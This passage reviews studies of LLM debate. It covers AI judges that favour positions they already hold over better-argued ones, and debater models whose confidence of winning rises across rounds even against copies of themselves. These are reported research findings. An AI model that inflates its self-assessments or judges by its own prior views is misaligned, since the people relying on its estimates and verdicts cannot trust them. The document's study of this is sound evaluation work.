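A judge's existing opinion can matter more than the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions. When both debaters wrote their speeches at the same time, each question received 24 verdicts, covering different pairs of debaters and both assignments of sides. On average, the judge chose the same position in 84.5% of the verdicts on a question. If the judge had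 always chosen the same position on each question, every debater would have won half its debates after swapping sides, however well it argued.

Models in this study won more often when they defended positions they had held before the debate, even though they seemed to argue better for the opposite side. When GPT-5-chat compared the same model's arguments for both positions, it usually rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. The judge may have shared many of the debaters' opinions and so favored those positions even when the arguments were worse. The ratings are not a definitive measure of quality either, because they come from another language model.

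With transcripts from the debate benchmark, other researchers could run some of the missing checks, such as whether longer speeches won more often. Cao and Zhao released their code and promised to release the 50 questions and the debate records, but the *DebateQA Benchmark Dataset* page on Hugging Face still contained no files in July 2026.

### Confidence that rises on both sides

A debate can also test a model without a judge deciding which argument is better. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) measured debaters' confidence. Ten models took part in 60 three-round debates on policy questions. After every round, each debater privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

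Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning should average 50%. Instead, average confidence was 72.9% after the first round and 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more.

Some debaters might have been confident because they expected a weak opponent. The researchers therefore had models debate copies of themselves, so neither side had an advantage in ability. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the copies were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence began at 50.0% but finished at 57.1%. Confidence also rose in a fourth condition, in which the copies could see each other's estimates.

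A single-turn confidence test would miss this rise. In such a test, a model answers many questions and gives a probability that each answer is right, and researchers compare these probabilities with its accuracy. A model that is right on 80% of the questions where it gives 80% confidence would pass. It might still become more confident whenever someone challenged it, but the test wouldn't detect this because it never presents an objection. The debate test also works on questions without a correct answer, since the two sides' chances must still add up to 100%.

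For the same reason, the main finding does not depend on the verdicts of the AI jury, which was unreliable. The jury awarded about 70% of the debates to the side opposing the motion. If the debaters accounted for this bias, the opposing side could reasonably estimate its chance of winning at 70%, but the other side should then estimate 30%, and the average would still be 50%.

Human debaters are overconfident too. The researchers cite a 2007 study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at about 65% on average, though individual estimates varied widely. Models may also overstate their chances because the prompt tells them to argue for a win, and they stay in that role when they estimate their chances. That could explain the high starting estimates, but it explains less well the rise from 50.0% to 57.1% among copies that began by accepting the stated odds. No one has tested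 whether the most overconfident models are also the worst at recognising a good objection, which would require debates on questions with known answers.
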